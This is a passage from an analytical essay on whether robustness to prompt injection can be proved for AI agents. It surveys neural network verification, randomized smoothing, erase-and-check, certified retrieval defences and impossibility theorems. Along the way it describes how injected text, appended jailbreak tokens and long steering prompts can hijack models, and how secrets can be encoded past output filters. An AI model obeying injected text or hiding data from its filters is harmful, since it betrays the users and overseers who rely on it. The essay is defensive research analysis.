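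| Length of text | Number of texts | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁵ | About 2 hours |
| 4 tokens | 1.6 × 10²¹ | About 50 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | About 10 million years |
| 6 tokens | 6.4 × 10³¹ | About 2 trillion years |
| 100 tokens | About 10⁵³⁰ | About 4 × 10⁵¹⁰ years |

If the machine had started when the universe began, about 13.8 billion years ago, it would by now have finished the five-token texts and less than 1% of the six-token ones. A machine a billion times faster would have finished only the texts of up to seven tokens, because each extra token multiplies the work by 200,000. The sentence asking for "Pancakes" on Friday is more than seven tokens long.

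The cost of testing rises just as quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000, sending the model every two-token text would cost about $800,000, and sending every three-token text would cost about $240 billion. The model accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, and the number of texts of that length has about 4.9 million digits. Even GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, can search only part of this space for weak points.

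### What the count leaves out

GPT-6 Astra also reads images. An icon of ten by ten pixels in 24-bit colour has about 10⁷²² possible versions, which is more than the number of 100-token texts. Agents also read several documents in one session, which multiplies the possibilities. There are about 10¹⁰⁶⁰ possible pairs of 100-token passages. After each action the agent reads something new, so its earlier actions become part of the next input.

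The same page can also reach a model in different formats. *BrowseSafe++* tested how well models detect injections when they receive a page as raw HTML, as simplified text (Markdown) or as an accessibility tree, the outline that screen readers use. All three contained the full injection. Of the attacks that GPT-OSS 20B detected, it flagged 18.49% in only one format. It detected 73.70% of all attacks in its best format and 87.68% in at least one of the three. A result for one format may therefore not hold for another, although the study measured whether models detect injections, not whether they obey them.

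The user's task, the agent's tools and the attacker's goal vary too. OpenAI lists ten tools for GPT-6 Astra, and a developer can combine them in 1,024 ways. One of the ten connects to tools made by other companies. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) argues that searching for better attacks toward one goal does not show that an agent resists attacks with other goals, and that tests have left out many goals, especially ones close to the user's own task.

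Finally, testing a text once does not show that the model will respond the same way every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with random sampling turned off where the model allowed it. Agents that could do a task still often failed to do it every time, because rounding and server load can change the output. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that failures were concentrated in a small set of unstable prompts, and that three runs of any other prompt were unlikely to reveal a failure. For each text, a tester would need about three million runs to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

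### Testing one text for each meaning

Most of these texts are gibberish, but testers cannot safely ignore them, because an attacker can send gibberish and text that means nothing to a person can still affect a model. Even without the gibberish, there would be too many texts to test. If only ten of the 200,000 tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible texts of 100 tokens, and the machine would have tested only about 4 × 10²⁹ texts if it had been running since the universe began.

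Grouping texts that mean the same and testing one from each group would be better than trying to test every text, but a model that handles one wording correctly may still fail on another. This problem is more basic than the number of meanings, which may also be too large to test.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In partition testing, they divide a program's inputs into classes and try one input from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, explain that this works perfectly only if every class is homogeneous, meaning that the program handles all the inputs in the class correctly or all of them incorrectly. Their example is a program that takes three side lengths and names the type of triangle. A tester might group the inputs by their correct answer and try one isosceles triangle. Even if the program gets that one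 right, it could still call another isosceles triangle equilateral.

Hamlet and Taylor also prove that one successful test in each class would prove the whole program correct if all the inputs in a class should produce the same output and the program does give them all the same output. But to sort the inputs this way, the tester must already know how the program treats every one of them, so the sorting itself amounts to the proof and the tests add nothing.

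There is also no computable rule that can choose tests for every program such that passing them guarantees the program has no errors, a 1976 result described in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997). The result does not strictly apply to a model with a limited context, which has finitely many possible inputs, but the obvious rule that would work for such a model is to test all of them.

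### Whether models respond to meaning or wording

Classes based on meaning would be safe if a model gave every wording of a sentence the same internal state before deciding what to do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard models almost never do this. If training starts from random weights, as it normally does, then with probability one no two different texts produce exactly the same internal state, meaning the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth functions inside the model. Exceptions can arise when developers round the numbers heavily to save memory, or deliberately give two tokens the same representation. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two texts that shared a state in billions of comparisons on six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning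 Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token.

Texts with the same meaning produce different internal states in a model, but the model may still act on them in the same way. For example, two slightly different states can lead to the same tool call. The claim that no attack exists requires only that every text's failure rate stays below the threshold. Experiments are needed to show how much wording matters in practice.

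*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models on harmful requests from users, first in a standard form and then in other forms with the same meaning. Between 5% and 13% of the requests that a model handled safely in the standard form got an unsafe response in at least one other form. These tests covered jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, but they show that testing only one form of a request can be misleading.

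Rewording a prompt can also change a model's response when nobody is attacking. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave small, older models some records to read and no task. In one setting, a model said in 60% of runs that it needed an instruction. The figure was 0% with one rewording of the prompt and 100% with another. Each model's broad behaviour, such as whether it usually wrote a file, stayed the same.

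Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways and found that sensitivity to wording varied widely between models. The latest models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed modest improvements. The study's score is the share of tasks completed after rewording divided by the share completed before, capped at 1. It can miss changes that cancel out, since an agent that fails ten more tasks after rewording but succeeds at ten others still scores 1.

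Two other studies found that wording had little effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 reworded questions with the originals on four models and detected no reliable change in the models' choices, though it notes that other rewordings might have an effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that rewording produced a statistically significant shift in models' preferences in 10% of comparisons, while changing the deployment setting did so in 37%. Even a reliable grouping by meaning might therefore need rechecking in each new setting.

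A good model's behaviour probably depends mostly on what a text means, so testing one wording can give a fair estimate of the model's average behaviour. But the claim that no attack exists must hold even for the worst text, and an adaptive attacker looks for the wordings that the model treats differently. Nobody has divided the possible texts into groups and proved that a model treats every text in each group alike.

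### Proving something about inputs nobody has tried

Engineers regularly prove things about systems that have too many possible inputs to test. Dijkstra (1970) explained why this is possible in *Notes on Structured Programming*, the source of software testing's best-known maxim, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers who treat the circuit as a black box can only try a sample, so, Dijkstra wrote, "our only hope lies in not regarding the mechanism as a black box". People often quote the maxim without this second part of the argument, that someone who looks inside may be able to prove what no amount of testing could show.

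The imaginary machine would test every pair of inputs to Dijkstra's multiplier in about five hours. A modern 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸ pairs (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), and testing them all would take the machine nearly 800 million times the age of the universe. Yet *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) proves 192 different designs of 64-bit multiplier correct for every pair. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, checked each proof in under seven minutes.

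Their method turns the circuit into algebra. Every wire carries a 0 or a 1. A gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs *x* and *y* are 1 computes *xy*, and a gate that reverses *x* computes 1 − *x*. A half adder, one of the small parts of a multiplier, adds two bits *a* and *b* and produces a carry *c* and a sum bit *s*:

*c* = *ab*

*s* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*

The half adder is correct if 2*c* + *s* always equals *a* + *b*. Substituting the two formulas gives

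2*c* + *s* = 2*ab* + *a* + *b* − 2*ab* = *a* + *b*.

This proves all four cases without trying any of them, because the algebra holds whatever *a* and *b* are. The whole multiplier must satisfy *S* = *A* × *B*, where *A* and *B* are the two input numbers and *S* is the output. Software starts with *S* − *A* × *B* and substitutes in the gates' formulas, working back from the outputs to the inputs. When everything cancels, the multiplier is proved correct for all 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs.

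The substitution works only if the expressions stay small enough to handle. In some designs, a complicated adder in the last stage makes them grow too large. Kaufmann and Saccomani used two methods to avoid this. The first replaces the adder with a simpler one and proves separately that the two adders always give the same output. The second finds simple relations between wires, like the one for the half adder, and proves each before using it. A single proof used as many as 16,997 of these relations.

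A compact circuit can still be hard to verify. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2017) reports that the time general-purpose logic solvers needed to verify multipliers grew exponentially with the number of bits, even though the formula describing a multiplier grows only with about the square of that number. The later proofs succeeded because they used human knowledge of how multipliers work.

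The proofs therefore depend on a precise specification and on a structure that lets one argument cover many inputs. Language models lack both.

One equation specifies a multiplier, but nobody has written one for "does only what the user would want". People do not always agree on what that requires, as Zhang and colleagues found with their two reviewers. Narrower requirements can be exact, such as a rule that an agent must never send a certain file to an outside address.

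Nobody knows a set of relations, like 2*c* + *s* = *a* + *b*, that would summarise what each part of a model does for every text, even though a developer can write down the model's every multiplication and addition as exactly as an engineer can write down a gate. People designed the multiplier out of adders whose functions they understood, whereas training set the model's billions of weights. Researchers can prove things about neural networks without such relations, but their methods have to work from the raw arithmetic. FIDES avoids the problem because its guarantee does not depend on how the model responds to any text.

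## What can be proved about a neural network

A proof about a neural network has the same form as a proof about a multiplier. Let *f* be the function the network computes, *X* a set of inputs and *S* the set of acceptable outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether

*f*(*x*) is in *S*, for every *x* in *X*.

For the claim that no attack exists, *X* would be the set of all texts an attacker could insert, *f*(*x*) the probability that the agent fails on text *x*, and *S* the numbers from 0 to ε. Programs called verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output lies outside *S*. If a verifier proves that there is none, the result is a certificate. Verifiers can produce certificates for some networks, but those networks are far smaller than language models, and the sets *X* are much narrower than "any text".

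### Every unit on or off

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum *x* of its inputs and outputs ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*). A unit is on when *x* is positive and off otherwise. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every unit, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard software can quickly check whether they allow a bad output, but *n* units have 2ⁿ combinations of states.

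*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver and applies it to 45 prototype networks for a system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which can each be on or off, giving about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The solver avoided checking most of them by considering a ReLU's on and off cases separately only when it had to. It proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

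They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long on the worst networks. This is because a network can encode a logical formula. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test networks of this kind in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Half of each network computes whether its inputs satisfy the formula, and the other half rejects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. Finding a counterexample then means finding inputs that satisfy the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such formula quickly.

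This result concerns the hardest networks to verify, and trained ones may be easier. In the 2026 competition, the best tools solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. They also settled all 186 questions about the aircraft networks, some of which had originally taken days, within a limit of about two minutes each.

### Pushing ranges through the layers

Bound propagation is faster but less exact. The verifier starts with a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. If the final range lies inside *S*, the verifier has proved the property.

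The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(*x*), and the network outputs the first minus the second:

ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) = 0.

If *x* lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that keeps only these ranges doesn't track that both units depend on the same *x*. It must therefore allow for one unit being 0 while the other is 1, so it gives their difference a range from −1 to 1.

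Bounding each unit with straight lines preserves some of that information. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and at least *x*/2. The difference between the two units is therefore at most (*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2 = 1/2, and the range shrinks to between −1/2 and 1/2. Splitting the problem by the sign of *x* removes the remaining error. When *x* is negative, both units are off and the output is 0 − 0 = 0, and when *x* is positive, both are on and the output is *x* − *x* = 0. The leading verifiers combine line bounds with splitting.

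Slack in the computed ranges grows with depth because each layer's output range becomes the next layer's input range. If every layer doubled the width of the computed range while the true width stayed the same, the computed range would be about a billion times too wide after 30 layers.

Attention adds more slack to the bounds. It lets one token draw on others by taking a weighted average of their values. Suppose two tokens both have the value 1, and an attacker's text can move each weight anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The weights always add up to 1, so the average is exactly 1, but a verifier that bounds the weights separately gets a range from 0.2 to 1.8. The model also computes the weights using products and exponentials of uncertain numbers, which do not split into two straight pieces as a ReLU does.

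### How large a network verifiers can handle

The table shows some of the networks in the 2026 competition and the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on them. It also includes a language model for comparison. A question counts as settled if the tool found a proof or a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers that can vary in the input | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
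| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a language model | About 117 billion | Any text | None |

The language model is about 850 times the size of the largest network in the competition, and more than a million times the size of the vision transformers, which resemble it more closely. Their designers had made them unusually shallow, with two or three layers, and had replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The 200 questions about them allowed each colour value in an image to change by at most 1/255 of its range, yet the winner left 77 unsettled within the limit of 100 seconds. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and this benchmark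 contained few known counterexamples that could have exposed a false proof.

VGGNet-16 shows that size alone does not determine whether a proof about a network is feasible. When only a few pixels can change, and only slightly, most units probably stay on or stay off for every allowed input, so a proof has few cases to check separately. Far less of a language model's computation stays fixed when an attacker can write any text.

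The sentence classifier comes closest to the problem of prompt injection. Its designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a separate language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checked every point in the smallest box containing those lists. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, it found a point that the classifier misclassified, even though training had targeted these boxes. Some of those points may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof for the other 418 boxes covers only the small classifier, and a new wording of a sentence could fall outside its box.

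Proofs about neural networks also tend to assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to create a separate category for counterexamples that were valid only to within 0.0001. When a language model chooses between two tokens with nearly equal scores, a numerical difference this small can change which one it picks and everything it writes afterwards.

### A vote over noisy copies

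Randomized smoothing avoids these difficulties by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to each of many copies of an input, runs the network on all of them and takes a vote. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network.

It works because a small change to an image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much, whatever the network does. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard formula. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of the copies vote for the winning answer, a majority vote cannot change within the certified radius

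*r* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes, the radius is about 1.16, measured as the straight-line distance between the two images' lists of pixel values. The software estimates *p* by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

Text has no small shifts of this kind, so the noise hides or replaces random tokens. Suppose a safety filter votes many times on a 100-token request, reading ten random tokens each time, and an attacker replaces *r* of the 100 tokens. Let *q* be the probability that the ten tokens include none of the replaced ones. When they include none, the filter reads exactly what it would have read without the attack, so the share of votes for any verdict can change by at most 1 − *q*.

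| Tokens replaced | *q* | Lowest possible vote, starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 76% |
| 5 | 58% | 53% |
| 6 | 52% | 47% |

The certified radius is five tokens because replacing a sixth could eliminate the majority. Showing the filter fewer tokens would increase the radius for a given vote, but would make it harder for the filter to identify what the request is about. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes this trade-off and notes that a filter that is always shown every token gets no certificate.

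Measured radii are similar in size. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified a safety filter based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. It certified a filter based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41 when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the request.

Other certificates cover different changes. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers small changes that preserve the meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a certificate that also counts inserted and deleted tokens. The certificate for SmoothLLM, an early defence against jailbreaks, depends on the assumption that an attack always stops working once noise has altered enough of its characters. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the assumption that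 it usually does. Both assumptions are about the attack, and an attacker may be able to write one that still works after the noise is added.

Most of these certificates also concern a single decision, such as whether a request is harmful. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with corrupted training data, explains why they do not carry over directly to generated text. One changed token alters the probabilities of all later tokens, and many of the resulting differences are harmless. If an agent generates a thousand tokens of reasoning before it acts, a small change can grow with each token.

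### Erasing the added text

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) obtained an exact guarantee for text without voting. They start from a filter that labels requests as harmful or safe. Their method, erase-and-check, protects this filter against jailbreaks in which the user adds tokens to disguise a harmful request.

Suppose an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to the end of a request. The software runs the filter on the whole request, then on the request without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to *d*. It rejects the request if the filter flags any version as harmful. One of those versions is the original request, so if the filter flags the original, the software rejects the request whatever the attacker added.

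The proof holds regardless of how the filter works or how clever the attacker is. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method had a certified detection rate of 92% on a set of harmful requests, which is the filter's detection rate on those requests when they are undisguised. The method still labelled 97% of safe requests correctly when it erased up to 20 tokens.

The number of checks depends on where the added tokens can be. These are approximate counts for a 200-token text with up to 20 tokens added per block, or up to 20 in total if they are scattered.

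| Where the attacker can add text | Growth in the number of checks | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | *d* | 20 |
| One block anywhere | *nd* | 4,000 |
| Two blocks anywhere | (*nd*)² | 16 million |
| Scattered single tokens | *n*ᵈ | 10²⁷ |

Here *n* is the length of the text. The last figure is the number of ways to choose 20 tokens out of 200, which is fewer than 200²⁰ but still too many to check one by one.

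The proof works for disguised jailbreaks because erasing the added tokens uncovers the original harmful request. In a prompt injection, the added text is itself the harmful part, so erasing it leaves a harmless email. Developers could instead use a filter that recognises injections, and erase-and-check would then guarantee that nobody can disguise a recognised injection by adding a few tokens. But an attacker can start with an injection that the filter doesn't recognise.

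Smoothing has a similar mismatch. Its certificates cover only inputs within a few changes of a known one, whereas someone who sends an email can choose every word. A larger radius would not solve this, because one large enough to include a whole new paragraph would also include honest emails with different contents, and a useful agent has to respond to those differently.

### Any text, but only in a few documents

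Some certificates cover arbitrary text, including injections, but assume the attacker controls only a limited number of documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives such certificates for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. The model answers separately from each small group of passages, and the software combines the answers so that a few bad ones can't dominate. For some questions, the paper proves a minimum quality for the final answer, even against an attacker who knows the defence and can write anything in a fixed number of passages.

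*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) discards less of the information in the documents. The main model answers from each document separately, and a smaller model checks the answers for contradictions. The software keeps the largest set of documents with no contradictions between their answers, breaking ties in favour of highly ranked sources, and gives only that set to the main model. Its theorem states that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the probability that a malicious document is kept falls exponentially as the number of documents grows.

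That theorem holds only if the contradiction checker is accurate enough. With 16 honest documents and four malicious ones, the checker must report a false contradiction between honest answers less than about 3% of the time, and there is also a limit on how often an attacker can make it miss a real one. The checker used in the paper was right on about 91% of ordinary test pairs and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. These scores do not measure the same errors as the theorem's condition, but they suggest that the condition is hard to meet. The guarantee for the large model therefore depends on an unproved claim about how the checker, a smaller model, behaves under attack.

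*SMSR* (2026) extends the approach to agents with long-term memory, provided the attacker controls only a limited number of the entries the agent may retrieve. All these methods need several independent sources for the same answer. A search engine usually has them, but an agent that opens one email from a colleague or reads a project's only instruction file has just one source.

### Short proofs from a network's inner workings

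The proofs about multipliers were short because engineers knew what each part did. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to get the same advantage for a trained network by working out what its parts compute, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They trained very small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, worked out how the networks did it, and used that explanation to prove a minimum accuracy.

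*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes a network's weights and an explanation of how they work, and computes a worst-case bound on the network's accuracy. Without an explanation, the program may have to try every input. A good explanation shortens the proof by letting the program treat many inputs together, and if the explanation is accurate, the bound stays close to the true accuracy.

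Every explanation was incomplete and left small errors with no pattern the proof could use, so the proof had to assume that they all pushed in the worst direction at once. Gross and colleagues call the accumulation of these errors a key obstacle, and it resembles the slack in bound propagation. They studied one-layer networks with attention but none of the other usual components. Their proofs also concern average accuracy over a known set of inputs, which is closer to practical robustness than to the claim that no attack exists.

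### The missing specification

Even an unlimited verifier would need a definition of *S*, and nobody has written a formula for what the user would want. Suppose an email reads "Please send the signed form to accounts." An agent should send the form if the user asked it to deal with the email, but not if the user only asked for a summary. *S* depends on the user's request, the email and often on facts stated in neither, such as whether the sender has the right to ask.

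Verification research has mostly avoided this problem by proving robustness. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes robustness as the requirement that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. Researchers can test this against the answer the network already gives, without defining a correct one. The equivalent rule for injection, that outside text never changes what the agent does, would be precise but wrong for most useful agents. For example, if a colleague's email moves a meeting from three o'clock to four, the agent should update the calendar.

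Requiring the agent to finish the user's task does not rule out a successful attack. In tests reported in *SecPO* (2026), the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, because an injection can expand the task without replacing it.

A developer could have a second model judge whether each of the agent's actions is what the user wanted, and try to prove that the judge would approve every action. This claim is precise because the judge, like the agent, is a fixed mathematical function. But an attacker's text might fool both models, so the theorem could be true even when an attack succeeds.

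Narrower rules can be stated precisely, but an ordinary program can enforce them by checking each tool call, as FIDES does. A proof about the model itself would be most valuable for the judgements that no such program can make, but nobody can yet state those precisely.

### What AI provers could add

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they could speed up several parts of this work. They are already good at building verifiers. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built one called vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It came second of 13 tools in the main part of the 2026 competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. It gave no wrong answers, while eight of the other tools, including the winner, gave at least one.

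AI systems might also find the explanations that short proofs need. People would not have to trust the system that found a proof, because a small, separate program could check it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require such checkable proofs from every competitor. NP-completeness doesn't rule out this progress, because a particular trained network may still have a structure that makes it easy to verify. But most complexity theorists believe that some networks have no counterexample and also no short proof of that fact for even the most capable prover to find.

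A prover also needs a precise statement to prove, and better proof search does not supply one. AI systems could help people draft specifications and find cases where a draft gives the wrong result. Someone would still have to decide whether the final version matches what users want, and a correct proof would not reveal a mistake in that decision.

Finally, a claim can be proved only if it is true. For current models, a strict version of the no-attack claim is probably false, because DeepMind's attacker succeeded in a third of its scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. If so, even a perfect prover could not certify the current model. It would return a counterexample, which would help developers train the next one.

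Developers would first have to train a model for which the claim holds, preferably one that is also easy to verify. Researchers already do this with small image classifiers, though this reduces their accuracy. One such network in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 of the range of each colour value. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Both limits allow far smaller changes than an attacker can make by writing an entire email.

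## Whether impossibility theorems settle the matter

A proof that every language model can be hijacked would make looking for a certificate pointless. Schneier said on 31 July 2026 that prevention is "impossible in the general case", which implies that such a proof exists, but a reader objected that the linked paper was about jailbreaks.

Neither of them names the paper. It may be Apostol Vassilev's proof about jailbreaks, which NIST, the American standards institute, had announced seven weeks earlier. Its conclusion is as sweeping as Schneier's, but nothing confirms the match. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* suggests another candidate, a July conference paper on how models identify who is instructing them. That paper covers the weakness that Ye and colleagues call role confusion, and its demonstrations also included jailbreaks.

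Schneier had been less certain in January. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on Schneier on Security, he and Barath Raghavan called general safeguards impossible with today's models. But they wrote "We honestly don't know" about whether a model that takes commands and outside text through one channel could ever be immune. The essay counts a user's own attempts to get forbidden answers as prompt injection, which may explain why Schneier would cite a paper on jailbreaks.

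### What a theorem has to rule out

A model that ignores all outside text cannot summarise email, but it is immune to indirect injection, so nobody can prove that every possible model is vulnerable. An impossibility theorem therefore needs a premise that excludes this model, usually that the system is useful in some sense, and it applies to real agents only if they satisfy that premise. If the theorem shows only that some model is impossible to protect, rather than all models that satisfy the premise, it may still be possible to protect others.

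Vassilev's proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a finite set of axioms for arithmetic always leaves some statements unsettled. Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails as a similar set of rules and concludes that some hostile prompt will get past them, however many rules developers write. But a single rule that rejects every prompt lets no hostile prompt through, so the conclusion can hold only for guardrails that let useful prompts through.

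The comparison with Gödel is weakest where it relies on infinity. Gödel's theorems are about all the whole numbers, whereas a model with a limited context can receive only finitely many texts. Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the comparison. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage, until finding a new attack takes more resources than attackers have. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of resistance to an attacker with specified resources.

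### A long enough prompt

The theorem closest to Schneier's remark concerns the model itself and not a filter around it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, however small, some prompt will make it do so reliably, provided the model fits their assumptions. They describe the model's output as a mixture of two components:

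P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ behaves badly and P₊ behaves well. The weight α is the share of the bad component before the model has read anything. Safety training can make α tiny, but they assume that it does not reach zero. The prompt then shifts the weights, because a model adapts its output to the text it has read. A prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to +1. The number β measures how much the two components differ from one sentence to the next. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives these lengths:

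| Initial weight of the bad component (α) | Sentences needed if β = 5 | Sentences needed if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| One in a trillion | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| One in 10¹⁰⁰ | 47 | 12 |

The first two rows are realistic for the Llama models that Wolf and colleagues examined. They estimated β at 5 to 20, and α at roughly one in 66 million to one in 11 trillion. The length that guarantees success grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds at most 1.4 sentences, as does generating a thousand answers and keeping the best-behaved one. A protective system message helps more, because each sentence in it adds two or three sentences to that length.

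Wolf and colleagues also tried this on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023. The model lost its agreeable manner after about three sentences, and a standard protective message delayed the change by about one sentence. They could not extract the two components from a real model, so they used a version trained to behave badly in place of P₋. They also found that β was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the same model before that training. From this they conjecture that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

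The mixture is the premise most open to doubt. Anyone can split a model's output into two parts on paper, but the theorem needs a bad part that stays bad whatever it reads and stays different from the good part however long the text. A small probability of a bad action is not enough. For example, an agent could have a one-in-a-billion chance of forwarding the user's mail on every turn, regardless of what it has read. The softmax ensures that any model that samples freely has some chance of misbehaving, but no prompt can raise this agent's chance. The agent has no persistently bad component, because the probability of a run of bad turns shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, whereas a bad component with a fixed weight α would keep that probability above some minimum.

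Real agents presumably fall between the mixture and the imaginary agent. The Llama experiments support the mixture for attitudes such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, but they used an old model and put the hostile text in the user's prompt. For prompt injection, P₋ would have to be a lasting tendency to obey outsiders even when their text arrives under a tool tag, which the experiments did not test. If the premise does hold for agents, better training will not protect them, since an ordinary document has room for 47 sentences. Wolf and colleagues mention keeping prompts short as a possible guardrail. They recommend methods that adjust the model's internal state while it runs, which their theorem does not cover.

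### Undecidable for programs, finite for a model

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge the meaning of a model's inputs or outputs. It starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Language models read and write programs, so no filter can correctly sort every program it might see into harmful and harmless.

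Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, which have limited inputs, outputs and memory. For the same reason, undecidability can't be used to refute the no-attack claim. Because the number of possible texts is finite, a program could compute the probability of failure for each one and compare it with ε. It would eventually stop with the right answer, so the question is decidable. This is also true when the model thinks before answering, because the thinking has to fit in the same context. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, which is absurdly large for current models.

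An agent that can run code and store files is closer to the unlimited machines of Rice's theorem, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, though its memory is still finite. Even for unlimited machines, the theorem only rules out a method that works on every program. Engineers can still prove particular programs correct and decline to build the ones they can't check. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but that result concerns the hardest networks, so engineers may still be able to verify particular networks.

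Another theorem in the paper does apply to bounded systems. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, such as encryption, and that the recipient may know how to undo it. If a filter must treat disguised harmful text as harmful, it has to allow everything or nothing, because any text could be harmful text in disguise. The weak premise is that a filter must meet this standard. Under it, even a weather forecast is suspect, because somebody might have agreed on a code in which the forecast means something harmful.

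Few developers would demand so much of a filter, but the theorem does matter for data theft. After a successful injection the recipient is the attacker, who may well know how to decode a secret hidden in an innocent-looking message, so a filter that searches outgoing text for secrets will never catch every one. A rule about who may receive the data avoids this problem. FIDES, for example, labels everything the model writes after reading a confidential file as confidential, so it doesn't have to recognise the secret.

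Glukhov and colleagues also show that individually harmless outputs can be harmful when combined. A filter that judges each output separately can therefore approve every part of a piece of malware. Even a filter that permits only two different outputs lets a user extract any text, given enough separate conversations and a model that follows instructions exactly. The user has to know how to combine the parts, which Glukhov and colleagues admit is not always realistic. An outsider who can plant one email has fewer chances to ask than a user does, but Glukhov and colleagues note that an agent's tools might combine the parts. They conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and use access controls. CaMeL and FIDES did this for agents two years later.

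### Filters weaker than the model

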